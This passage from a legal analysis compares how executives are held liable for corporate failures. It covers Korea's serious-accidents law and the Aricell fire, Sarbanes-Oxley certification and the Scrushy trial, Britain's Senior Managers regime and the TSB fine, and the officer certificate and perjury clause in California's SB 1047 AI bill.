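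The Act places duties on the "responsible manager", meaning the person with the authority and responsibility to represent the business and run it as a whole, or someone of equivalent standing in charge of safety. That person must set up procedures to find and fix hazards, check that the procedures work, provide a budget for safety, help the safety managers do their jobs properly, and prepare a manual for serious accidents. These duties resemble the steps in Australia's officer duty, but the Korean offence requires that the breach cause a serious accident.

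The penalty for a fatal accident is at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $677,000), according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts battery maker CEO's prison term* (2026). The prison term can reach 30 years. Korean law combines a duty to organise, which a manager can breach by doing nothing, with penalties far heavier than those in American food and drug law.

### The Aricell fire

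On 24 June 2024, a fire at Aricell's lithium battery factory in Hwaseong killed 23 people, mostly Chinese nationals (The Star, *South Korean court cuts jail time for battery CEO*, 2026). A battery had exploded there two days earlier. Prosecutors charged the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, under the Act.

Park said that he was a figurehead and that his son ran the company. According to 오마이뉴스's *"바지사장" 주장 아리셀 대표 꾸짖은 법원 "중처법 모면? 설득력 없다"*, the trial court did not believe him, because he had received detailed reports from his son, had given instructions on particular matters, and could have taken back the powers he had delegated at any time. The judges said that before the Act, courts had mostly punished site and factory managers, because chief executives had no direct duty or did not know of violations. They said the Act would fail in its purpose if a chief executive could easily pass the new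 duty to someone else. In September 2025 the court found that Park had intentionally breached his duties and sentenced him and his son to 15 years each.

The company had reached settlements with some of the families, which Korean courts commonly treat as a reason for leniency. The trial judges gave the settlements little weight. They described a cycle in which companies spend as little as possible on safety, pay bereaved families after an accident and receive a lighter sentence, while other companies learn from the example.

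In April 2026 the appeal court cut Park's sentence to four years and his son's to seven. The company had settled with the families of all 23 victims, and the court counted this heavily in Park's favour. It also acquitted him of failing to provide an emergency exit on the floor where the fire started, because the regulations required an exit for the building but did not mention each storey. The 오마이뉴스 commentary objects that on this reading a five-storey factory would need an exit only on the ground floor. It also alleges that the company went around the families' negotiators, calculated compensation for Chinese workers at Chinese wages and made payment conditional on a signed request for leniency. If so, the settlements were poor evidence of the families' forgiveness.

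South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the sentences on 20 October 2026. 오마이뉴스's *23명 사망 '아리셀 참사' 박순관 아리셀 대표 대법서 징역 4년 확정* reports that the judges did not regard the son as head of the business, so his longer sentence came from more ordinary offences, such as causing death by professional negligence. The Act had made it possible to convict the father, who was further from the daily work.

The ruling also settled several questions about what the Act requires, as 홍 summarises in *대법, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정…항소심 감형 유지*. The head of the business is whoever has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, regardless of title. A written procedure for assessing risks is not enough to meet a company's duty. Aricell's procedure did not deal specifically with fires and explosions at a lithium battery plant, and the company had carried out no assessment since 2023.

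Prosecutors must also connect a missing procedure or budget to the deaths. The courts found this connection despite the acquittal over the emergency exit, because Park's failures had led to the deaths through the carelessness of the staff responsible for safety. This reasoning makes the Act easier to use against chief executives, since prosecutors do not always need to find a specific safety regulation that the company broke.

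### Appointing a safety chief

The word "or" in the Act's definition gave large companies a possible way to protect their chief executives. Many appointed a chief safety officer and argued that this person was now the responsible manager. In December 2025 a court in Yeoju accepted the argument and acquitted a chief executive after a subcontractor's worker died on a raised work platform. The lawyer 홍, in *[기고] 중대재해처벌법상의 경영책임자는 CEO인가, CSO인가?* explains that the company had given its safety officer the final say over safety budgets, staffing and organisation. The court reasoned that a specialist might protect workers better than a chief executive handling everything. Critics suspect that such appointments exist mainly to keep chief executives out of court.

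The Supreme Court's Aricell ruling narrows this protection. The head of the business and the safety officer are each responsible for the areas where they have the final say, and both are liable if failures by both cause the accident. A chief executive who delegates safety but keeps control of the overall budget will probably remain liable for underfunding safety. This seems sensible, since the safety officer can hardly be blamed for money that someone else refused to spend.

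The question is harder for corporate groups. A quarry collapse at the building materials company Sampyo killed three workers, and prosecutors charged the group's chairman. In February 2026 a court acquitted him because he was not the chief executive of the subsidiary that ran the quarry. According to the 오마이뉴스 commentary, the court accepted that he had decided to raise production targets and had ordered digging beneath the stockpile that collapsed, but treated these as matters for the group as a whole. It convicted only site managers. The Supreme Court's later definition, which does not depend on job titles, would help prosecutors in a similar case, though they would still have to prove that the chairman had the final say over the subsidiary.

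### Who goes to prison

Korean courts convict chief executives fairly often but rarely jail them. The published counts cover different periods and stages of the process, so they don't match exactly.

| Source | What it counted | Guilty | Sent to prison | Suspended prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 세계일보 | Judgments up to 17 March 2025 | 33 | 5 | 26 |
| 아시아투데이 | Managers whose sentences were final by the end of 2025 | 46 | 2 | 42 |
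| 경향신문 | Cases in the Act's first four years | 65 | 6 | 85.7% |

The first row comes from 세계일보's *‘23명 사망’ 아리셀 대표 ‘중처법 최고형’ 징역 15년*, which cites a construction research institute, and the second from labour ministry figures in 아시아투데이's *중대재해 확정판결 22곳 공표…경영책임자 실형은 1명뿐*. The last is from 경향신문's *'죽어도 늘지 않는, 너무나 가벼운' 중대재해처벌법, ‘산재 공화국’을 벗어나지 못하는 이유*, which also reports that courts suspend only 36.5% of sentences in ordinary criminal cases. Courts acquit defendants under the Act more often, in 10.7% of cases compared with 3.1% of ordinary criminal cases. Most of the 1,521 accidents had not reached a court. Investigators had sent only 18% to prosecutors and were still investigating 60%.

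Few of the early convictions involved large companies. The Act at first applied mainly to workplaces with at least 50 regular employees and to construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. According to 아시아경제, 12 of the companies convicted by August 2024 had fewer than 50 employees but were working on construction projects above that threshold. Of the nine convicted manufacturers, two had between 50 and 100 employees, four had between 100 and 300, and three had more than 300. None of the five prison terms counted by 세계일보 involved a large company.

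The shipbuilder Samkang S&C received a fine of 2 billion won, the highest under the Act by the end of 2025, and its former chief executive was sentenced to two years in prison. Workers had died there in March and April 2021 and again in February 2022, soon after the Act took effect. The company's 2024 sales were 159 billion won. The average fine on companies was only 110 million won, roughly $74,000.

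Executives do not always go to prison, even after repeated deaths. Five workers died at the steelmaker SeAH Besteel's Gunsan plant after the Act came into force. In November 2026 a court gave the company's former chief executive and the former plant manager the same two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years (김, 2026, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*). The same month, a court acquitted the chief executive of an air cargo handler in Incheon after a tractor crushed a worker who was repairing it. 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026) reports that the safety manager and a team leader received suspended sentences. Punishment usually stopped at that level before the Act as well.

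A draft sentencing guideline published in September 2026 would do little to change this. According to the 오마이뉴스 commentary, the draft's normal range is 18 months to four years, and a settlement with the family would count strongly towards suspending the sentence.

### The chief executive who did not know

Suppose Anna's company makes medicines at ten plants. No one above Anna, including the chief executive, Martin, has ever heard of the faulty relief valve.

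In the United States, Martin's risk under the *Park* rule depends on whether the valve affects the product. If it contaminates a batch of medicine that the company then ships to another state, prosecutors could charge him even if no patient falls ill. They would show that he could have changed how the plants handled failed tests. His ignorance would not be a defence, and he would struggle to argue that he was powerless over ten plants, since Park could not make that argument about 16 warehouses. He would have to persuade a jury that he had a good system and no warning that it was failing. If the reactor explodes and kills a worker but no bad medicine leaves the plant, the food and drug law does not apply.

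In South Korea, Martin's risk under the Act depends on whether anyone is seriously hurt. The Act covers serious accidents at work and serious accidents to members of the public, including those caused by defective products. A contaminated batch that killed a patient could put him at risk, as could an explosion that killed a worker. After an explosion, prosecutors would ask whether he had set up a procedure that brought failed tests to someone able to act, provided money for repairs, and checked that the procedure worked. If he had done none of this, his ignorance of the valve would result from his own breach. His ignorance would help him only if he had built a proper system and someone below him had ignored it. He might also escape conviction if a safety officer really had the final say over these matters.

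The Korean rule gives Martin a clearer idea of what he must do in advance. Under the American rule he cannot be sure that any system of delegation is good enough, but he faces at most a year in prison for a first offence without fraud. The Korean rule is harsher on paper, because a failure to organise can bring years in prison. Korean judges have mostly responded by suspending the sentence, so Martin would probably get a criminal record but avoid prison.

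## What does it add to make a named executive sign or hold a listed responsibility?

In most of the trials described so far, prosecutors had to reconstruct after an accident what an executive had known and what her job had covered. Some laws try to put part of this on record beforehand. American securities law makes chief executives sign a statement about their company's accounts, and British financial regulation makes each bank write down which senior person is responsible for what. Both rules followed financial scandals, but legislators can copy them for other dangers. Early drafts of SB 1047, a California AI bill, copied the signed statement.

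### What a chief executive certifies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The Act requires two certificates, which differ in wording and consequences.

Section 302, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2010), covers every annual and quarterly report that a listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. The chief executive and the finance chief must each certify that:

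1. They have reviewed the report.
2. To their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of an important fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading.
3. To their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances.
4. They are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, have evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and have reported their conclusions.
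5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in the controls.
6. They have reported any significant later changes to the controls.

An executive who knows nothing can truthfully sign the second and third items. The fourth is more demanding because she vouches for a system that is supposed to keep her informed. If she never built one, her statement is false even if the accounts are right. But section 302 contains no penalty of its own, and the SEC enforces it through the agency's rules.

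The criminal penalties are in section 906 (18 U.S.C. § 1350). It requires the two executives to certify that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances "in all material respects". The certification omits the words "to my knowledge", but an executive commits the offence only if she knows that the report falls short. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if she certifies "willfully". The section does not define "willfully", but American courts usually take it to mean that the defendant knew her conduct was unlawful, which would be true of most people who knowingly sign false accounts.

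Under section 304, executives can lose money even if they knew nothing about any misconduct. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and finance chief must repay the bonuses they received, and the profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the year after the faulty accounts came out. The wording does not limit this to their own misconduct.

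### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, who founded the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face a criminal charge under the Act. In March 2003 the SEC sued him and the company over an alleged accounting fraud, and HealthSouth fired him, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). Prosecutors charged him that November. Their indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* (U.S. Department of Justice), lists false certification alongside conspiracy, several kinds of fraud and money laundering.

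Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty. Five of them had been HealthSouth's finance chief, and all five testified against Scrushy, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy found not guilty on all 36 charges*. Scrushy did not testify. His defence was that his subordinates, including all five finance chiefs, had committed the fraud, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case*. In June 2005 a jury in his home town of Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count.

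Lawyers disagreed about what Scrushy's acquittal meant for the new certificate. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), one called the verdict "a real blow" to what Congress intended, and another concluded that "the 'I didn't know' defense is still alive and well". John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, blamed the venue. Scrushy was a well-known local philanthropist who hosted a Christian television programme, and Coffee thought jurors with business experience in a neutral city would have convicted him quickly. Earlier that year a jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, although he also claimed not to have known about the fraud.

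The venue may explain Scrushy's acquittal, but his certification of the reports could hardly have prevented it. Only one of the 36 counts concerned certification, and to prove it prosecutors had to show that he knew the reports were false. His knowledge was also the main issue in the fraud charges, so jurors who doubted it had to acquit him of both certification and fraud.

The fourth item in section 302 would have been more awkward for him. By his own account, five finance chiefs had hidden a huge fraud from him, though he was supposed to have designed controls that brought such information to the top. He could have replied that good controls can fail when the people running the finances conspire to defeat them. Still, the argument would have been about what he had done to find out, and not knowing about the fraud would not have been a complete answer.

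Scrushy fared worse in civil cases, in which a claimant has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. He settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007. Two years later a court found him liable to HealthSouth for $2.88 billion, which his lawyers said he did not have, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009).

### Giving each responsibility an owner

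Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Parliament provided for it in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to most other financial firms. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. The regulators hoped the regime would make it easier to hold individuals to account, according to the Bank of England's *Strengthening accountability in banking* (2014).

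The regulators designate certain posts as senior management functions, including chief executive, finance chief and head of internal audit. A bank needs a regulator's approval to fill most of these posts. The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as maintaining the bank's crisis recovery plan, and the bank must give each one to a senior manager.

When a bank applies to have a manager approved, it submits a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person will answer for, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA and FCA Consult on New Banking Regulatory Regime* (2014). It also keeps a management responsibilities map showing how the individual statements fit together, which should make any gap between two managers' jobs visible before it causes trouble.

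The main legal consequence is the duty of responsibility in section 66B(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). A regulator can discipline a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement in an area she was responsible for and she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. She need not have known about the breach. The usual penalty is a fine, and she does not get a criminal record.

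Under Parliament's original design, the manager would have had to prove that she had acted reasonably. The Treasury proposed replacing this "presumption of responsibility" with the present duty, according to a set of slides titled *Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, and Parliament agreed. The change removed the most severe feature of the original design, and the regulator now has to prove that the manager's steps fell short. A senior manager is therefore in a better position than a company in a British safety prosecution, which bears the burden of proof itself.

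The 2013 Act also created an offence for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager made the decision, agreed to it or failed to try to stop it, that she was aware it might bring the bank down, and that her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. People often call the offence reckless banking, although the word "reckless" isn't in the definition. It applies only if the bank fails, however dangerous the decision was, and causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove because banks tend to fail for several reasons at once.

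### TSB's chief information officer

One of the clearest examples of the regime in use is the fine given to a technical executive at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its computer systems to a new platform over a weekend. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost at once, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB took until December to resolve everything. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time.

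The Spanish bank Sabadell had taken over TSB and wanted to move it onto Sabadell's technology. TSB hired SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, to build and run the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish part of SABIS before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers with which TSB had no direct contract.

TSB's records clearly showed that Abarca was accountable for the migration, the relationship with SABIS, and the risk that the move would disrupt the bank. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for complying with the outsourcing rules, but their written division of duties assigned SABIS to him.

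TSB had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with every one. In October 2017 a report to the board raised the concern that TSB could not see the full risk it was taking on through SABIS and its suppliers. In February 2018 SABIS had still not finished its system for managing those suppliers.

On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. Some tests remained, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal nothing worrying. Three of the four suppliers it considered critical had also confirmed that they were ready, though most of the assurances came with unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board that SABIS was prepared for the move, which would be practically impossible to reverse. "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon," he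 wrote. The board's papers included a 972-page memo recommending the move, but not the SABIS letter.

The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter. He had not asked for an updated version, checked whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier failures. The PRA relied on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 rather than the duty of responsibility. The rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulator's requirements.

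The PRA found that Abarca had made errors of judgement outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his post, but made no finding that he had been reckless or dishonest. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, according to Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration*.

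Abarca had some points in his favour. He had been instrumental in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017, consultants had written more than 40 reports on the project, and TSB's own risk and audit teams had given the board their opinions. But the case against him was strong, because he had personally vouched for a supplier after months of evidence that it was struggling. He settled, so no tribunal decided whether a reasonable chief information officer would have done more.

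Signing did more damage to Abarca than to Scrushy, because the regulator only had to show that Abarca lacked good enough grounds for saying SABIS was ready, not that he knew it was unready. The attestation itself was evidence of how little he had relied on. The decision does not settle how far a senior manager answers for other people. As the law firm Macfarlanes points out in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, the findings were about what Abarca himself had told the board, and a future case might concern failings by a manager's subordinates.

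### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators want to keep individual accountability but halve the regime's administrative burden. They consulted in July 2025, and most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. That month, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced that the government would repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and leave the subject to the regulators' rulebooks. Firms had complained that they had to update the statements whenever someone provided temporary cover or a reporting line changed, but some respondents said the statutory rules stopped firms from diluting responsibilities.

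In October 2026 the regulators proposed a second round of changes, some of which depend on a bill now before Parliament. The largest would abolish the certification part of the regime, under which firms check each year that about 139,000 less senior staff are fit for their jobs. The regulators would also drop nine prescribed responsibilities, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). For some posts, including the head of internal audit, firms would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment, but the people appointed would still owe the duty of responsibility.

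Firms would no longer have to send revised statements and maps to the regulators, though they would have to keep current versions. This would save paperwork but somewhat weaken the evidence. A statement is most useful when nobody can later dispute what it contained, and a regulator with its own dated copy does not have to rely on the firm's records to establish that.

The regulators would also abolish the category Abarca was in, "other overall responsibility", because they think firms have used it too freely as a catch-all. Other senior managers would take over the responsibilities, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). A&O Shearman describes the change as affecting banks, but National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) limits it to firms that only the FCA regulates. If it does affect banks, an executive like Abarca could become a senior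 manager's delegate. Investigators would then have to ask how well that manager had supervised him, the question that made Tony Gibson's trial in Auckland so long. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators aim to publish final rules by the end of June, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

### Named managers under the Online Safety Act

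Parliament used a narrower version of the idea for social media and search companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager who can make sure it complies. If the company commits an offence by failing to comply, a named manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty of an offence.

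The manager is responsible for the company's reply to Ofcom, not for the safety of its website. That makes the offence fairly easy to avoid, but it gives one person a strong reason to make sure Ofcom gets accurate answers. Other provisions deal with safety more directly by making it an offence for a company to defy certain Ofcom orders, including some about protecting children. A clause like section 37 can make the company's officers guilty too.

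### What section 37 leaves to the prosecutor

When an executive has signed a certificate or holds a listed responsibility, the authorities may have less to prove than they would under section 37. The table includes two examples, the section 906 certificate and the duty of responsibility.

| Under section 37, the prosecutor must prove | With a signed certificate | With a listed responsibility |
|---|---|---|
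| The company committed an offence | Not needed, but the certified report must fall short of the law | The firm must have broken a regulatory requirement |
| The defendant was senior enough | The law names the posts whose holders must sign | The firm has already named her as a senior manager |
| Her job covered what went wrong | The certificate shows what she vouched for | The statement of responsibilities usually shows it |
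| She consented, connived or neglected her duty | The prosecutor must prove that she knew the report fell short | The regulator must prove that she did not take reasonable steps |

The third row would matter most in a large company. After the pipework failure on Shell's North Sea platform, a prosecutor looking for an individual to charge would have had to work out who was responsible for the inspections. With a list, the prosecutor would have had a name, or several if more than one person had held the post. Strathclyde council's instruction to its Director of Roads likewise identified who was responsible for a single task.

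The wording of the law matters in the fourth row. Suppose Anna, the operations director who never saw the email about the faulty relief valve, had signed a certificate in January stating that the results of failed safety tests would reach her. Under a rule like section 906, she would not be liable, because she believed what she signed. Under the standard the PRA applied to Abarca, she would have to explain what she had checked before signing, and the unread email would count against her.

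## What did early drafts of California's SB 1047 ask a senior officer to sign?

Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful AI models that did not become law, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify every year that the company had followed the bill's safety rules. Under the drafts from that spring, the officer would have signed under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie could have led to prison. The version that reached the governor still required the signature but no longer included the perjury clause.

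Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied mainly to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It required their developers to guard against "hazardous capabilities". A model had a hazardous capability if it could make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

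### Three certificates

The bill contained three certificates, and much of the later argument ran them together.

- **Before training.** A developer might conclude in advance that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The bill called this a positive safety determination. It spared the developer most of the other duties, and in return the developer had to certify the basis for its conclusion.
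- **After training.** A developer that had not reached this conclusion beforehand had to test the finished model. If the tests then supported the conclusion, it had to certify compliance and supply its methods and results.
- **Every year.** A developer that could not reach the conclusion at all had to certify annually that it was complying with the safety rules. Only this certificate had a named signatory, "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer".

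All three went to the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. The annual certificate also had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, and assess the risk that the company's safety plan would not be enough.

In the original bill, the penalty of perjury applied only to the certificate made before training. The officer's certificate was simply "an annual certification of compliance". But the Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the front of the bill, described the officer's certificate and then said in the next sentence that the bill was "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". Anyone who read only the digest would have thought that the officer was at risk from the start. The digest mentioned perjury because California has to reimburse local agencies for some of the costs that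 state laws impose on them, except when those laws create or widen a crime.

An analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), shows the same arrangement in the 20 March version. By then Wiener had added some protection for a developer that wrongly cleared a model in good faith. It would count as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other safety rules. The 8 April text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept this protection and still had no perjury clause for the officer.

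The version of the bill that the California Legislature printed on 16 April added "under penalty of perjury" to the officer's annual certificate and to the certificate made after training. Other amendments that day eased the requirements on developers. Considering whether a model qualified for the lighter rules, now called a limited duty exemption, became optional. The bill also shortened the list of outside guidance developers had to follow, removing any practices "commonly or generally recognized" by experts in universities and non-profit organisations, which would have been risky for an officer to certify under penalty of perjury.

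| Version | Before training | After training | Officer's annual signature | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, 20 March, 8 April | Perjury | No perjury | No perjury | Frontier Model Division |
| 16 April, 5 June | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury | Frontier Model Division |
| Final text, 3 September | No certificate | Statement within 30 days of first use, no perjury | Statement, no perjury | Attorney General |

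### What counts as perjury

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person who certifies something under penalty of perjury commits perjury if she wilfully states as true a material matter that she knows to be false. An honest mistake is therefore not perjury. The maximum sentence is four years.

Suppose Dana, the chief technology officer of an AI developer, signs the annual certificate under the June version of the bill. Six months later, criminals use the company's model to shut down a power grid, which its tests had given no reason to expect. Whatever harm this causes, Dana has not committed perjury if she believed that the company had followed the rules.

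If a senior officer's safety team told her it had skipped a test required by the company's own plan, and she certified compliance anyway, prosecutors would have a strong case against her, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

The case is harder if Dana signed without asking anybody. Under section 125 of the Penal Code, a person who states without qualification something she does not know to be true is treated as if she knew it was false. Dana therefore could not count on deliberate ignorance to protect her, although a genuine belief that the company had complied should. Carlos Abarca of TSB would probably have escaped a perjury charge, because he relied on too little evidence but did not lie.

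### The claim that developers could go to jail for mistakes

The perjury clause became one of the most contested parts of the bill. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, promoted the idea that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing" to foresee how people might misuse their products. Others claimed the bill gave the Frontier Model Division "police powers" to jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, published by the think tank Brookings, quotes both claims and calls the second hyperbole.

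Neither claim fits the text. Failing to foresee something is not perjury, for the same reason that protects Dana. The Division would have reviewed certificates, published summaries of them, written guidance, collected fees and advised the state's Attorney General about possible violations. It could not have arrested or prosecuted anyone, and ordinary prosecutors and courts would have handled any perjury case.

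The word "developer" may have caused some of the confusion. In the software industry it usually means a programmer, but in the bill it meant whoever created, owned or was responsible for the model, which in practice would be a company. A programmer would not have signed the annual certificate. The other two certificates named no signatory, so a company could have asked a more junior employee to sign them, and critics could fairly have objected to that. The bill would have covered few start-ups, particularly after June, when it began to require that the computing power used in training cost more than $100 million.

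In the versions from February to 5 June, the perjury clause applied to certificates about compliance and about whether a model qualified for lighter rules. Developers only had to give the Division a copy of their safety plans, although according to Brookings, some critics believed they had to submit the plans under penalty of perjury.

But the critics were right that the bill involved criminal law. It carried criminal liability because it widened the crime of perjury from the day it was introduced, and from April it did so for a named senior officer.

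The bill's critics might have done better to attack the civil penalties, which did not depend on anyone lying. Under the June version, printed by the California Legislature, the Attorney General could sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation, though not for violations before 2026. A company that cleared a model for the lighter rules could lose that protection if it overlooked a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it, even if that developer had not published its finding. The protection for good-faith errors might not have helped, because the company had to report the mistake within 30 days of the end of training, and a flaw could easily come to light later. The company could then have owed a large penalty for an honest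 mistake, though its officers would not have gone to prison for it.

### Could anyone truthfully certify that a model was safe?

The better objection is that an honest officer might have been unable to sign. In April, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), complained that developers had to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury despite the degree of certainty those determinations required. CalChamber correctly described the perjury clause, which then covered only the certificate made before training.

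That certificate was a strange thing to swear to, because it covered a model that did not exist yet and that nobody could test. The developer had to allow for later modifications, and a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to bring it out. There was no agreed test for any of this, and there is still no equivalent of the pressure test an engineer can run on a relief valve.

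Early drafts of SB 1047 partly addressed the difficulty of proving a model safe by letting developers compare it with another model. A developer could clear a model if it would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one already cleared. The officer would swear to the basis for a forecast, and an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not perjury. A developer with doubts could forgo the certificate and follow the full safety rules.

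In June Wiener also changed the standard. The developer now needed only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The bill added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This addressed most of CalChamber's complaint about certainty, but not the complaint that nobody knew which tests would provide the assurance.

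The officer's annual certificate raised a different difficulty, because she would be confirming that the company had complied with the rules, and some of them depended on judgement. Many were easy to check, such as the requirements that the company be able to shut the model down promptly and that it send the Division its safety plan. But the company also had to refrain from training a model while an "unreasonable risk" of disaster remained, and to take any other measures that were "reasonably necessary". Two competent engineers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the company had obeyed either rule.

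There was no agreed test, so the bill let each company choose its own. The company's safety plan had to identify the tests and results it would treat as sufficient, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Dana could truthfully certify that her staff had run those tests and got those results. The certificate also had to assess the risk that the plan would fail, so she could record her doubts there. An officer who wrote that the tests might miss something, and explained why, would be very hard to convict.

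On balance, the objection succeeds against the original pre-training certificate and mostly fails against the annual one. A vaguer rule would also have made it harder to prove that an officer knew the company had broken it. Richard Scrushy's jury doubted that he knew about false accounts, which are far more definite than an "unreasonable risk". A cautious lawyer would still have warned Dana about signing, so the clause might have frightened honest officers more than it threatened dishonest ones.

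### What changed by August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, the last four from July to September. The first large revision came in June, when a California State Assembly committee proposed abolishing the exemption for models cleared as safe. This removed the main reason for the pre-training certificate. The committee's proposal would also have required independent audits from 2028 and placed the Frontier Model Division under a new Board of Frontier Models.

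In August, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee cleared the bill with amendments that Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant. The AI developer Anthropic had asked for changes, and the headline of Crouse's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (2024) attributes the amendments to the company. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

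The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. In the final text, published by the California Legislature, the officer's certificate became a "statement of compliance". The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign it, but it now went to the Attorney General. The company had to submit one within 30 days of first using a model, and every year for as long as the model remained in use. The digest of the final text lists "Local Program: NO", where earlier versions had "YES", because the bill no longer widened any crime.

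The final bill kept the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but mainly to approve regulations. Under the earlier drafts, a specialist office would have read every certificate and published a summary of its findings. The final bill instead sent the statements to the state's lawyers, who might not have had engineers to help them. Independent auditors would have filled some of the gap. Their annual reports would have begun in 2026, two years sooner than the Assembly committee had proposed, and companies would have had to publish redacted copies.

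The officer also had to describe how she had checked that the company was complying, including what material she had read, what tests supported her statement, and which outsiders she had relied on. This made the statement more useful, because she could not easily complete it without doing some checking. Under the same requirement, Abarca would have had to disclose that he was relying on his supplier's letter, and TSB's board might then have asked more questions.

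Nothing in the bill punished the officer personally for a false statement. The developer was responsible for submitting the statement, and the Attorney General could enforce the bill through a civil action. A court could order a developer to comply or to compensate people it had harmed. The large civil penalties, still up to 10% and 30% of the cost of the computing power, applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. If a lie had been discovered before any such harm or threat, the company would have paid fairly little under the bill, though other laws, such as those on fraud, would still have applied.

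The final bill was stricter with auditors than with executives. It prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation and set civil penalties for those who broke their duties intentionally or recklessly, up to $10 million in total for related violations. It is hard to see why the outsider who checked the company's work should face a specific penalty for lying when the executive who ran the work did not. A civil penalty for officers who knowingly signed a false statement would have fixed this without restoring perjury, and would have avoided the argument about jail.

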